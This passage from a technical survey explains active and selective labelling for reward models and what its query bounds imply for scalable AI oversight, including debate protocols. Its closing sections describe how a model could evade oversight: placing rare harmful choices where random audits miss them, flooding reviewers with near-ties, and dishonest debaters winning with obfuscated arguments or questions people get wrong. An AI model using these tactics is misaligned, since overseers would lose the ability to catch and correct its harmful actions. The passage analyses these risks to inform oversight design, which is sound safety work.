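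The usual determinant argument for bounding the number of queries also has a gap when applied to APPO as printed. The argument needs every compared pair to have a norm above Γ, but APPO redraws the first reply after testing a pair, so it may show the person a different pair from the one it tested. If the new pair's norm is below Γ, the comparison may add almost nothing to the data matrix.

### Half the labels for a language model

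Ji and colleagues used a different rule, ADPO, in their experiments. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A reply's reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. The dataset already contains two replies for each prompt, so ADPO decides only whether to ask the person to compare them.

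ADPO requests a human label when the model's rewards for the two replies differ by less than a cut-off, which was 1.5 in the main experiment. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a cut-off of 1.5 means that ADPO requests a label unless one reply has at least an 82% predicted chance of being preferred. For the other pairs, it trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a human label. The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but its explanation and query counts show that the rule described here is the intended one.

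The experiment used Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. ADPO used about 32,000 of the labels, or 52%. Ji and colleagues then compared average scores on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Training | Human labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
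| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO, cut-off 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 |
| ADPO, cut-off 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.59 |
| ADPO, cut-off 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, cut-off 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 |
| Cut-off 1.0, without the model's own labels | 40,000 | 58.44 |
| Cut-off 1.2, without the model's own labels | 43,000 | 58.50 |

ADPO matched full DPO with about half the labels, but the results are weak evidence for how it selects them. Ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when it stopped at 35,700 labels, so the remaining labels added little however they were chosen. When ADPO skipped the confident pairs instead of labelling them itself, it scored lower than DPO did at 35,700 labels, despite using more labels. ADPO's lead also depends on one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five tests, it averages 0.3 points below full DPO.

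Much of the reduction in label requests also comes from training the model on its own predicted labels. At a cut-off of 1.0, ADPO requested 16,000 labels with this training and 40,000 without it. Training on a prediction widens the gap between the two rewards, whether or not the prediction was right, so the model becomes more confident and requests fewer labels. At this cut-off, the model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 27.9 before any preference training to 20.4.

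ADPO is a form of margin sampling with a fixed cut-off, since it uses the estimated gap and ignores the width, while APPO uses the width and ignores the estimated gap. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of APPO does not carry over to ADPO, so ADPO's measured saving of 48% does not test the bound of d²/g_0². Whether the difference between two rewards is a good measure of a model's uncertainty is a separate question.

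### Choosing pairs for a fixed budget

Other methods leave out the decision whether to ask. Someone sets the number of labels, and the learner chooses where to spend them. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use a neural network to estimate rewards that need not be linear in the features. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, makes one query in every round and chooses both the item and the pair:

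1. It picks the item that has the most uncertain difference between any two candidates.
2. It takes the candidate with the highest predicted reward as the first of the pair.
3. It takes as the second the candidate with the highest plausible reward, which is the prediction plus an allowance for uncertainty about its difference from the first. Another version draws a random score for each candidate, with more spread where the uncertainty is greater, and takes the highest.
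4. It retrains the network with the new answer.

After n labels, the reward lost on the item where the final choice is worst is at most of order √(d̃/n), where the effective dimension d̃ measures how varied the candidates' features are. Ignoring constants, a loss of at most 0.1 takes 10,000 labels if d̃ is 100, and 0.05 takes 40,000. Because d̃ is a sum over the run and can grow with n, this bound shrinks only if d̃ grows more slowly than n. Verma and colleagues state that their rate improves on earlier methods by a factor of √(d̃·ln n).

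Which item the learner asks about matters because the guarantee covers every item. Verma and colleagues cite a result showing that a learner that picks items uniformly at random can have a worst-case loss that does not shrink with more labels. Neural-ADB's bound is the same whether the gaps are wide or narrow, and the algorithm has no rule for stopping early on an easy problem.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a bound that does depend on the gaps. They assume a linear reward and a fixed collection of prompts with two replies each, so the learner chooses only which pair to label next. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must correctly predict the preferred reply for every pair in the collection.

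Standard methods for this problem try to reduce uncertainty as such. A G-optimal design, for example, spreads the labels so as to minimise the largest width over all pairs. Zhao and Jun object that a wide interval that lies entirely above zero already settles which reply is preferred, whereas a narrow interval that contains zero does not. They therefore divide the width by the gap. If z is the difference between the features of two replies and θ* is the vector of true weights, the best division of the labels minimises the largest value of

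(norm of z in the inverse information matrix)/|z·θ*|.

The information matrix is the data matrix with each pair weighted by how strongly its label responds to a change in the score. If ρ is the smallest value achievable by any division of the labels, about ρ²·ln(1/δ) labels are enough, ignoring constants and another logarithm.

Suppose ten types of pair share no features, and one has a gap of 0.1 while the other nine have a gap of 0.5. A G-optimal design gives each type a tenth of the labels, and the largest squared ratio is 10/0.1² = 1,000. The best division gives each type labels in proportion to one over its squared gap. This lowers the largest squared ratio to 1/0.1² + 9/0.5² = 136, so the learner needs about a seventh as many labels, and about 74% of them go to the type with the 0.1 gap.

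The learner does not know the true gaps, so it has to estimate them as it goes. Zhao and Jun describe their bound as the first for this problem that depends on the particular gaps. With the logistic link, the bound's leading term matches a lower bound up to a constant that depends on how large the scores can be. They also give a simpler greedy method, and report that both methods needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

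This approach uses the most labels on the closest calls, whereas a learner with a floor or the option to abstain leaves them unresolved. For a learner that minimises regret, confusing two nearly equal replies adds little regret, and confusing the second and third best adds none. But Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks all the replies correctly, because later training uses the whole ranking. Every near-tie therefore matters as much as any other pair, and adding one type with a gap of 0.01 to the example would raise the squared ratio from 136 to more than 10,000. Their analysis assumes there are no exact ties, because no number of labels could settle one.

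## What happens when the error estimate is wrong

If the width is too large, the learner asks for labels it does not need. If it is too small, the learner makes confident mistakes on items it never queries, so no label corrects them.

### Too wide and too narrow

A learner whose width is twice as large as necessary needs four times as many labels before it stops. With two candidates, a radius of 138 and a gap of 0.2, it needs 13,800 labels on one type of item instead of 3,450. Its picks on unqueried items are still right. The waste is easy to notice because the labels keep matching what the scorer already predicted. An organisation can then lower the radius, much as the practical versions of COAL and SAGE did.

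Lowering the radius too far gives no such warning, because the new mistakes fall on items that the learner skips and so never gets labels for.

Suppose a scorer has learned from old data that people prefer the longer of two replies. On arithmetic questions, which make up 100,000 of the million items and share no features with the rest, people prefer the shorter reply by 60 to 40. The longer reply's true lead is −0.20, but the scorer estimates it at 0.30. Suppose this estimate counts as much as 100 labels, and the width shrinks at the usual rate as new labels arrive.

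| Width at the start | Labels on arithmetic questions | Regret on arithmetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | about 620 | about 30 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20,000 |

Both widths, 0.35 and 0.25, understate the scorer's error of 0.50. With a width of 0.35, the learner still queries because the width exceeds the estimated gap. The new labels average −0.20, and about 150 of them bring the estimated gap down to zero. The learner stops with the right pick after about 620. With a width of 0.25, it never queries and loses 0.20 on every question, as margin sampling did on the rare type described earlier.

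### When no available model is right

The width can also be too small because the class of models does not contain the true scores. Suppose the best available model, h̄, is off by up to b on every item, so that |h̄(x) − h*(x)| ≤ b. As long as h̄ is in the version space, the scorer is within w_t(x) of it, and therefore

|h_t(x) − h*(x)| ≤ w_t(x) + b.

The learner can keep its unqueried picks right by adding b to the width and querying whenever |h_t(x)| ≤ w_t(x) + b. Labels shrink w_t(x) but not b, so even after unlimited labels the learner keeps querying every item on which h̄ gives a lead of at most b. The true gap on such an item can be as large as 2b. If the gap is below b, h̄ may rank the wrong candidate first, and if it is between b and 2b, h̄ ranks the right one first but the learner cannot confirm this. With b = 0.05, the learner may never settle an item on which people split 55 to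 45.

The query bound changes accordingly. On a queried round, the true gap is at most 2(w_t(x) + b), so a gap above ε requires a width above ε/2 − b. By the lemma on large widths, the number of such rounds is of order

β·dim/(ε/2 − b)².

For ε = 0.2, raising b from 0 to 0.05 quadruples this number. At b = 0.1, there is no bound left.

The radius has to grow too, or the learner will eventually eliminate h̄. The best model's squared error can be as large as b² on each labelled item, or b²·N over N labels. With b = 0.05, this total reaches 138 after about 55,000 labels and the published radius of 1,630 after about 650,000, ignoring constants. So some of the looseness in the published radius protects the learner against small misfits. With b = 0.01, the total stays below 138 after a million labels.

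A larger radius widens the plausible range by more than b, because the test for the version space limits only a model's total distance, all of which may fall on one type of item. If ten types of item share no features and each has a tenth of the labels, the width on any one type levels off at about √10·b, or 0.16 for b = 0.05.

Zhu and Nowak extend their abstention result to this problem. They assume that some model in the class gives a probability of "yes" within b of the true one on every item. Their learner keeps a larger version space so that it still contains this model, and it does not need b as an input. The number of labels stays of the same order, up to logarithmic factors.

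The guarantee holds only if b is at most the target error e. Even then, the excess Chow's error is of order e·θ·ln(d/(e·τ·δ)), which can be much larger than e. With θ = d = 10, τ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and all constants set to one, an excess error of 1% requires e to be about 0.00006, so the model's probabilities would have to be that accurate on every item. The less practical algorithm of Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy needs no assumption about b.

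### Substitutes for the width in neural networks

Reward models, which score the replies of language models, are usually neural networks with billions of weights. Their version space is too large to search, so practical methods estimate the width in other ways. All the methods below can produce an estimate before the person answers, but they differ in coverage and in whether the width shrinks as labels accumulate.

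An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points. The standard deviation of their scores serves as the width. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such methods for reward models, including one ensemble of 20 small networks that share a language model and another of eight sets of adjustments to the language model itself. More labels usually bring the members closer together, but no rate has been proven. Coverage fails when the members share an error. For example, if they all wrongly learn from the data that longer replies are better, they agree and the width is small.

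The spread of an ensemble's rewards can also overstate its uncertainty about a preference, because predicted preferences depend only on the differences between rewards. Suppose one member scores two replies at 1.0 and 0.8, and another scores them at 3.0 and 2.8. Both put the first reply ahead by 0.2, yet the standard deviation of each reply's reward is 1.4. *RewardUQ* reduces this effect with a penalty that keeps rewards near zero. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by scoring pairs instead of single replies.

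Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random share of the units, repeats the prediction many times, and takes the spread of the results. For a final layer in which unit i contributes c_i to the score and drops out with probability p, the usual rescaling gives a variance of

p/(1 − p) · Σ c_i².

This formula does not include the number of labels. If 100 units contribute 0.05 each and p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.17, and it stays at 0.17 after a million more labels unless training changes the contributions. Dropout therefore does not guarantee coverage or a width that shrinks as labels are added.

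The Laplace approximation measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their best fit. A steep rise means that the labels determine the weights well. For the last layer, the standard deviation of a score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Here z is the embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent a reply, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This is essentially the closed form for linear scorers, so the width shrinks as labels accumulate, as long as the embedding stays fixed. With the full theoretical multiplier, the width also has coverage if the true reward is linear in the embedding. Otherwise, the error again includes the misfit b, whose size is unknown.

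In practice, the multiplier is much smaller. The running example used 40, or about 12 with the smaller radius, while *RewardUQ* uses 0.5, although on a different scale. To save computation, *RewardUQ* also gives every comparison a weight of 1 in H. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the correct weight is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, where p is now the predicted preference. Unless the penalty on large model weights dominates H, this simplification at least halves the standard deviation.

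A last-layer method also ignores uncertainty about all the other weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to about 512 weights but trains about 6 million. Xu and colleagues use a related method, SNGP, which computes a similar norm from random features of the embedding. SNGP also limits how far each layer can stretch its input, so that the width grows with distance from the training data.

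Neural-tangent-kernel bounds extend the linear formula to all the weights. In an extremely wide network, training barely moves any single weight, so the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the score with respect to the weights. Theory for methods such as Neural-ADB relies on this approximation. Coverage then requires a network much wider than those in ordinary use and a true reward that the linear model can represent. Zhu proves that active learning with neural networks can come close to the lowest possible number of labels, but his theorems apply only to his own algorithms, not to the shortcuts above.

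| Substitute | Coverage | Does the width shrink as labels accumulate? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | No guarantee; fails if members share an error | Usually, without a proven rate |
| Dropout | No guarantee | Not necessarily |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | No guarantee with the multipliers used in practice | Yes, for a fixed embedding |
| Linear formula with the theoretical multiplier, last layer | Yes, if the embedding is fixed and the reward is linear in it | Yes |
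| Neural-tangent-kernel bound | Yes, if the network is wide enough and the kernel fits the true reward | Yes |

### How often confident predictions are wrong

*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident when the plausible ranges of the two rewards do not overlap. A learner that queries only close calls would skip such pairs, so its confident errors would go unlabelled.

The study trained four methods on about 62,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset and repeated the training on two other datasets, the larger with about 273,000. It tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of reply pairs with known preferences. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the two methods that needed the most computing resources ran only on models of up to 4 billion.

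The Laplace method scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the embedding fixed did much better when they started from language models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. As models grew, the rate of confident correct predictions rose faster than the rate of confident errors fell. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns from size to greater overconfidence in the larger models.

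The bounds looked well calibrated on average, with an error below 0.01 for the two models the study examined most closely. But this measure sorts predictions into bins by their bounds and compares averages, so it can hide errors on part of the data. Suppose a bin contains pairs with an upper bound of 0.6 on the probability that people prefer the first reply. If the true probability is 0.5 for nine tenths of the pairs and 0.9 for the rest, the average is 0.54. That is below the bound, so the calibration error is zero, even though the bound is 0.3 too low for a tenth of the pairs.

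*RewardUQ* ranks methods by a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident errors. If a method predicts 100 of 110 pairs correctly, about 3.4 additional confident correct predictions offset one additional confident error. That trade-off may suit some uses, but the proof behind the gap rule requires that there be no confident errors.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter pairwise model on 6,766 human comparisons and sent its most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. This stronger model replaces a person as the costly labeller. As a control, they sent the same number of random pairs. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of 11,943 comparisons in which a reply's style often conflicts with its correctness.

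| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls takes more time. Choosing uncertain pairs still gives higher accuracy than choosing pairs at random when the total time is the same. On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for judging a random 42.5% in 541 seconds.

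The reward model still made many confident errors when its most uncertain pairs went to a judge. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong reply has the more attractive style, and the reward model alone was right on only 44.9% of them, which is worse than chance. Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the hard comparisons to 65.3%. The judge alone reached 78.9%, so many of the reward model's mistakes were on pairs that it did not mark as uncertain.

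The researchers also used this combination to train a language model. When the judge decided about 18% of the pairs, the trained model won 29.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard test, against 28.5% with random selection and 28.1% without a judge. These differences are small, and on MT-Bench, another test, random selection did slightly better at one of the three settings. The reward model never learned from the judge's answers, so it would repeat its confident errors. Xu and colleagues suggest retraining it on those answers and say that uncertain pairs could also go to human annotators.

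### Choosing training labels by uncertainty

Cercola and colleagues retrained the scorer on the answers, which came from another reward model in place of a human annotator. The scorer is a reward model that uses Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. To choose a pair of replies, the learner draws plausible rewards from the Laplace approximation and takes the reply with the highest one. The second reply is either another strong candidate or the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain, and a mixing weight sets the balance between the two.

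After 1,400 comparisons, the best mix reached 59.7% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 56.1% for random selection, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, always choosing a strong candidate as the second reply did best, at 63.5%, compared with 58.7% for choosing it purely for its uncertainty and 54.9% for random selection. The larger experiment was a single run, and random selection did worse with more data, which suggests considerable noise. The results therefore support choosing pairs actively, but give little support for the Laplace width as a measure of error.

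*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can reinforce its own errors when its confident mistakes become training data. The models in the study answered each mathematics problem several times and treated the most common answer as correct. Performance improved at first and then collapsed. The majority answers became less accurate before the collapse, and training remained stable when the researchers removed the wrong ones.

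The researchers then let the learner request the true answers to 20% of the problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for models of three sizes. The third row gives the scores when the problems selected are those on which the model's own answers are most spread out, which resembles querying the smallest gaps.

| How the learner chose the problems | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
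|---|---|---|---|
| No true answers | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| At random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Most spread-out answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers to all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Selecting problems by spread did about as well as selecting them at random, and neither clearly improved on using no true answers. Spread picks out problems on which the model's attempts disagree, so it misses those on which most attempts agree on the same wrong answer.

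CARE, Wang and colleagues' method, uses two small classifiers instead. One predicts whether the majority answer is right. The other predicts how much the true answer would change the training signal if the majority is wrong. In training, each attempt gets a positive weight if it counts as correct and a negative weight otherwise, standardised within the group. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer, two are right, and one gives another wrong answer. The weights based on the majority answer are then 5.3 away from those based on the true answer, close to the maximum of 5.7, so training on the majority answer pushes the model in largely the wrong direction. If none of the eight attempts is right, the distance is only 2.8, because the weights based on the true answer are all zero.

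Part of CARE's advantage comes from discarding problems that seem unreliable but not worth a label. The competing methods also improved when they trained only on the true answers they had requested. CARE requests true answers only for problems it rates as unreliable, so it does not check a wrong majority answer that it rates as reliable.

### Auditing the skipped items

Labeling a random sample of the skipped items can reveal such errors. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among skipped items is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 1% the chance of drawing such a sample is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Among a million skipped items, that still allows up to about 10,000 errors. Lowering the limit to 100 errors would take an error-free sample of about 30,000 items.

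The errors may also be concentrated in a small group. If a fault affects one item in a thousand, 300 audits have a 74% chance of missing it.

When people disagree, one label cannot show whether a pick was wrong. On the arithmetic questions, the scorer predicts that 65% of people will agree with its pick, but only 40% do. These questions make up a tenth of the items, so overall agreement is only 2.5 percentage points below the prediction, and detecting that shortfall takes roughly 1,000 audits. Within the arithmetic questions, the shortfall is 25 points, about twice the standard error of 16 labels. About 160 random audits would yield that many arithmetic labels, but someone would have to think of examining arithmetic separately.

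Audits can also correct the scorer if it learns from them. In the example with a width of 0.25, about 16 audit labels on arithmetic questions bring the estimated gap below the width, and the learner then starts to query these questions under the gap rule. If the learner audits 1% of skipped items, or about 10,000 per million, this happens after about 1,600 arithmetic questions, and the regret falls from 20,000 to about 350. With only 300 audits per million, it takes about 53,000 arithmetic questions, and the regret is still about 10,700.

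### Calibrated thresholds

Another approach accepts some errors and controls their rate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses language models to judge which of two replies people would prefer. A cheap model judges first and passes the comparison to a stronger one if its confidence is too low. The user chooses the required level of agreement with human judgements. On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot replies, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement when it judged every comparison. The selective method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a judgement on almost 80% of the comparisons, even with much cheaper models such as Mistral-7B.

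A calibrated threshold works even when the true scores do not belong to a known class of models, but the calibration items must resemble the later ones, and the threshold guarantees agreement only on average. If the system accepts 800,000 comparisons with 80% agreement, people disagree with it on 160,000 of them. Those disagreements may be unavoidable, for example if people split 80 to 20 on every item. But the average would also be about 80% if the system disagreed with people on every comparison in one tenth of the set and agreed with them on 89% of the rest. The gap rule would prevent this second case, but only if its width covered the scorer's error on that tenth.

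## What the bounds say about human judgements in AI oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines it as correctly rewarding desired behaviour even when people cannot judge it efficiently.

Much of the problem is a shortage of human time. When an AI agent changes a program, a reviewer can read the agent's log, study the surrounding code and work out whether the change is harmful. If that takes four hours, reviewing 10,000 changes a week would require 1,000 full-time reviewers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. They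 cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code.

The total cost in human judgements has two factors:

human judgements = decisions sent to people × judgements per decision.

The bounds on selective labelling limit the first factor, and the theory of AI debate provides limits on the second. In AI debate, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a person judges the outcome.

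### How many judgements a debate needs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a debate can need only a constant number of human judgements, however long the work in dispute. In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her work. The other, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and consults a person when the step is a matter of opinion. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob can find it by redoing the work.

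This result has three main conditions. Alice must be able to write her work as steps that people could check one by one if they had the time. The debaters must be able to predict what people would say about any step. People must always give the same answer to the same question.

Because people often disagree, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also analyse random answers. Alice then states the probability that a person would say yes at each step. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. The judge needs on the order of a² answers, where a is the largest factor by which the task can magnify small errors in these probabilities, for the same reason that resolving a gap of g takes on the order of 1/g² labels. For a task that reports the average opinion in a population, a is about 1. If the task is to say whether an odd number of people said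 yes, a can be as large as the population, because one changed answer reverses the result.

The number of answers is constant in that it does not grow with the length of the work, but it is very large. With a = 1, the published protocol tests Alice's figure to within 1/600 and uses about 20 million answers, yet it guarantees the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning. The paper recommends the constants from a computer-checked version of the proof over the printed ones.

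Even when one human judgement is enough, the debaters may have to do too much work. If Alice supports her claim with q sub-claims, supports each of those with q more, and continues for m levels, Bob may have to search on the order of q^m sub-claims to find the false one. If he can't search that many, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is too hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem for arguments that small errors in the sub-claims do not overturn.

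*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of the 99 papers on a topic support her, and so most do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 do not support her, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance falls to one in 50. The protocol measures this sensitivity by ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Alice loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit.

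Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that the protocol calculates, and Alice must defend it with further sub-claims. After m levels, a person judges the one that remains. Each run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^m. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs, with one judgement each, are enough to expose a false claim with 95% probability. Judging every sub-claim at the bottom level would take about 970,000 judgements. With six levels, about 12,300 runs are needed.

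Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that a protocol needs on the order of ρ^m queries if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. This lower bound counts both Bob's own predictions and people's answers, so it does not show that people must answer that many questions. In the same setting, doubly-efficient debate needs only one human answer, but Bob must do on the order of q^m work.

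Their protocol also relies on an agreed rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If 40 of the 66 papers study the same unusual group of people, each paper may be correct, but together they may provide little more evidence than one.

### Why an inspected bit is not a human judgement

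Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort in *Debate is efficient with your time* by the number of bits read from the input and the debate transcript. They prove that, for an input of n bits, reading on the order of log n bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. This class, called PSPACE/poly, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and a short hint that depends only on the length of the input.

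Suppose a circuit with a million logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that 20-bit number, then three more bits: the gate's output and its two inputs. For harder problems, Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate and then apply this method to the circuit that judges it.

The paper's figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input is the minimum for any problem in which every input bit matters. The upper bound also depends on the size of the judging circuit, and is about 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates.

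In the example, 20 of the 23 bits are an address, and software can check the other three against the rule for that gate, so none of the bits is a human judgement. A person asked whether a 2,000-word study has a serious flaw may have to read all of it, roughly 100,000 bits, to give a single judgement. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the count.

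### Why multiplying the two bounds is only a heuristic

In the running example, the second term of the query bound is 34,500 with all constants set to one. Multiplying it by the number of judgements per debate gives 34,500 judgements at one per debate and about 6.6 million at 190, but no theorem supports either total.

The selective rule relies on labels that follow the probabilities given by f*, but a debate adds its own errors. On a factual question that informed people would always answer correctly, the gap is 1. If a debate gives the right verdict only 60% of the time, the gap in its verdicts is 0.2, and the learner needs about 25 times as many labels. Repeating each debate makes the verdicts more reliable but uses more judgements.

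The two factors may also depend on each other. Suppose nine tenths of decisions need 10 judgements each and the other tenth need 1,000 each, for an average of 109. If the learner is unsure only about that difficult tenth, every decision it sends to people needs 1,000 judgements. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on the idea of "selective debate", which could decline some questions while keeping regret bounded.

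Debate theory also doesn't bound how many debates AI systems need before they argue well. In the plan of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, people judge debates during training, and the trained systems later debate without human judges. The theorems limit only the number of judgements in each debate.

### When the items come from a model in training

The bounds based on the disagreement coefficient require the items to be independent draws. During training they are not, because the items are the model's own replies and every update changes how it replies. UK AISI notes that in reinforcement learning the data distribution shifts as the model's behaviour improves. The bound based on the eluder dimension still applies, but it can be much larger. A developer could freeze the model, collect a batch of replies and apply the smaller bound to that batch, but might have to pay for new labels after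 each update.

Training can also increase the small-gap count T_ε. If a model learns to write replies that are all about equally good, people will split more evenly between them. In a stream of a million pairs, raising the share of near-ties from 10% to 50% adds 400,000 to the query bound.

### When people make the same mistake

All the regret bounds compare the learner with f*, which describes the labels people give. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one by 60 to 40, f* ranks the wrong answer first. A learner with no regret will always choose the wrong answer, and more labels will only make it more certain of that choice.

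UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots as possible causes of errors in human judgements. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

AI assistance can make the labels worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies labellers who may rely on an AI assistant instead of making their own effort. Suppose the assistant is wrong, and people who think for themselves reject its choice by 60 to 40. If one labeller in six copies the assistant, the labels split evenly, and if more do, the wrong choice wins. The paper includes test tasks on which the assistant is made to give a wrong label, which careful labellers are more likely to correct.

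Debate has the same weakness because a person judges the final step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe. One of its main assumptions is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) tries to weaken this assumption. It allows people to be wrong on a small share of questions, say 1%, without anyone knowing which ones. Bob can replace the human answers to up to 1% of questions with his own, so Alice wins only if her argument survives any such replacement. In a comment, Wei Dai objected that the answers relevant to a particular claim may be a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob could replace all of them.

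The 1% error rate also depends on the distribution of questions. People may be right on 99% of the questions they normally face but often wrong on the unusual questions that debaters steer them towards. Selective labelling can have a similar effect. If people are wrong on 1% of a million items and the learner queries 34,500 of them, all 10,000 errors could be among the queried items, which would make the error rate on those items 29%.

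Wei Dai also asked how anyone could check the assumed error rate without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that larger or more expert teams can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Another option is to make the protocol tolerate more errors until the AI stops making useful progress, then reduce the tolerance slightly. Irving acknowledged that this method sets the tolerance based on competitiveness rather than safety.

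### When a near-tie hides serious harm

Using regret to measure mistakes assumes that a wrong choice does little harm when reviewers are almost evenly split. Suppose 51% of reviewers prefer the safe version of a program and 49% prefer one with a security hole, because few of them notice the hole. Choosing the dangerous version adds 0.02 to the regret, however much damage follows. A learner with a floor of 0.2 may stop querying such pairs before it has determined which version more reviewers prefer.

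When the stakes are known, the learner can take them into account. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) weights errors by money to keep the share of accepted dollars with a wrong label below a chosen limit. A learner with a floor could also multiply the possible loss on each item by the item's value before deciding whether to query. This would not help with the security hole, because nobody knows in advance which program has one.

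Buhl and colleagues instead limit how much damage an error can do. Their agent works in an offline data centre, which staff reset after each job. They require the maximum damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, to be small compared with the total value at stake. A low average error rate would not be enough if a single decision could cause a disaster.

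### When the model can choose where to fail

Guarantees in learning theory usually allow a small share of failures, which occur at random according to the data distribution. UK AISI warns that in the worst case for safety, an advanced model can control where its failures occur.

The gap rule offers some protection when a model chooses the items, because a valid width holds even for items that an adversary chooses. But suppose the width is too small on one item in a thousand, and each such item has a gap of 0.2. Over a million rounds, the regret on these items is at most about 200 if items arrive at random, but it could reach 200,000 if a model can produce such items at will.

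A model that acts to avoid detection would make very few harmful choices. If it makes ten among a million and reviewers audit a random 1% of the items, they have about a 90% chance of missing all ten. The model could also use up the reviewers' time by producing many near-ties.

Debate protocols vary in how well they resist a dishonest debater's choice of questions. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over questions, so it allows failures on a small share of them. The protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues gives an honest debater a chance of exposing a false answer on each question. It still assumes that the person at the final step answers correctly, so a dishonest debater can look for questions that people get wrong.

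### Whether anyone has published a label count

In research papers from 2025 and 2026, no developer or institute appears to have used one of these query bounds to calculate how many human labels it would need to oversee an AI system. Companies may have made such calculations without publishing them as papers. Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

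To calculate a bound on the number of human labels, a developer would need a useful value of the eluder dimension for a large neural network, which the known results do not give. The developer would also have to predict the number of near-ties among replies that the model has not yet written.

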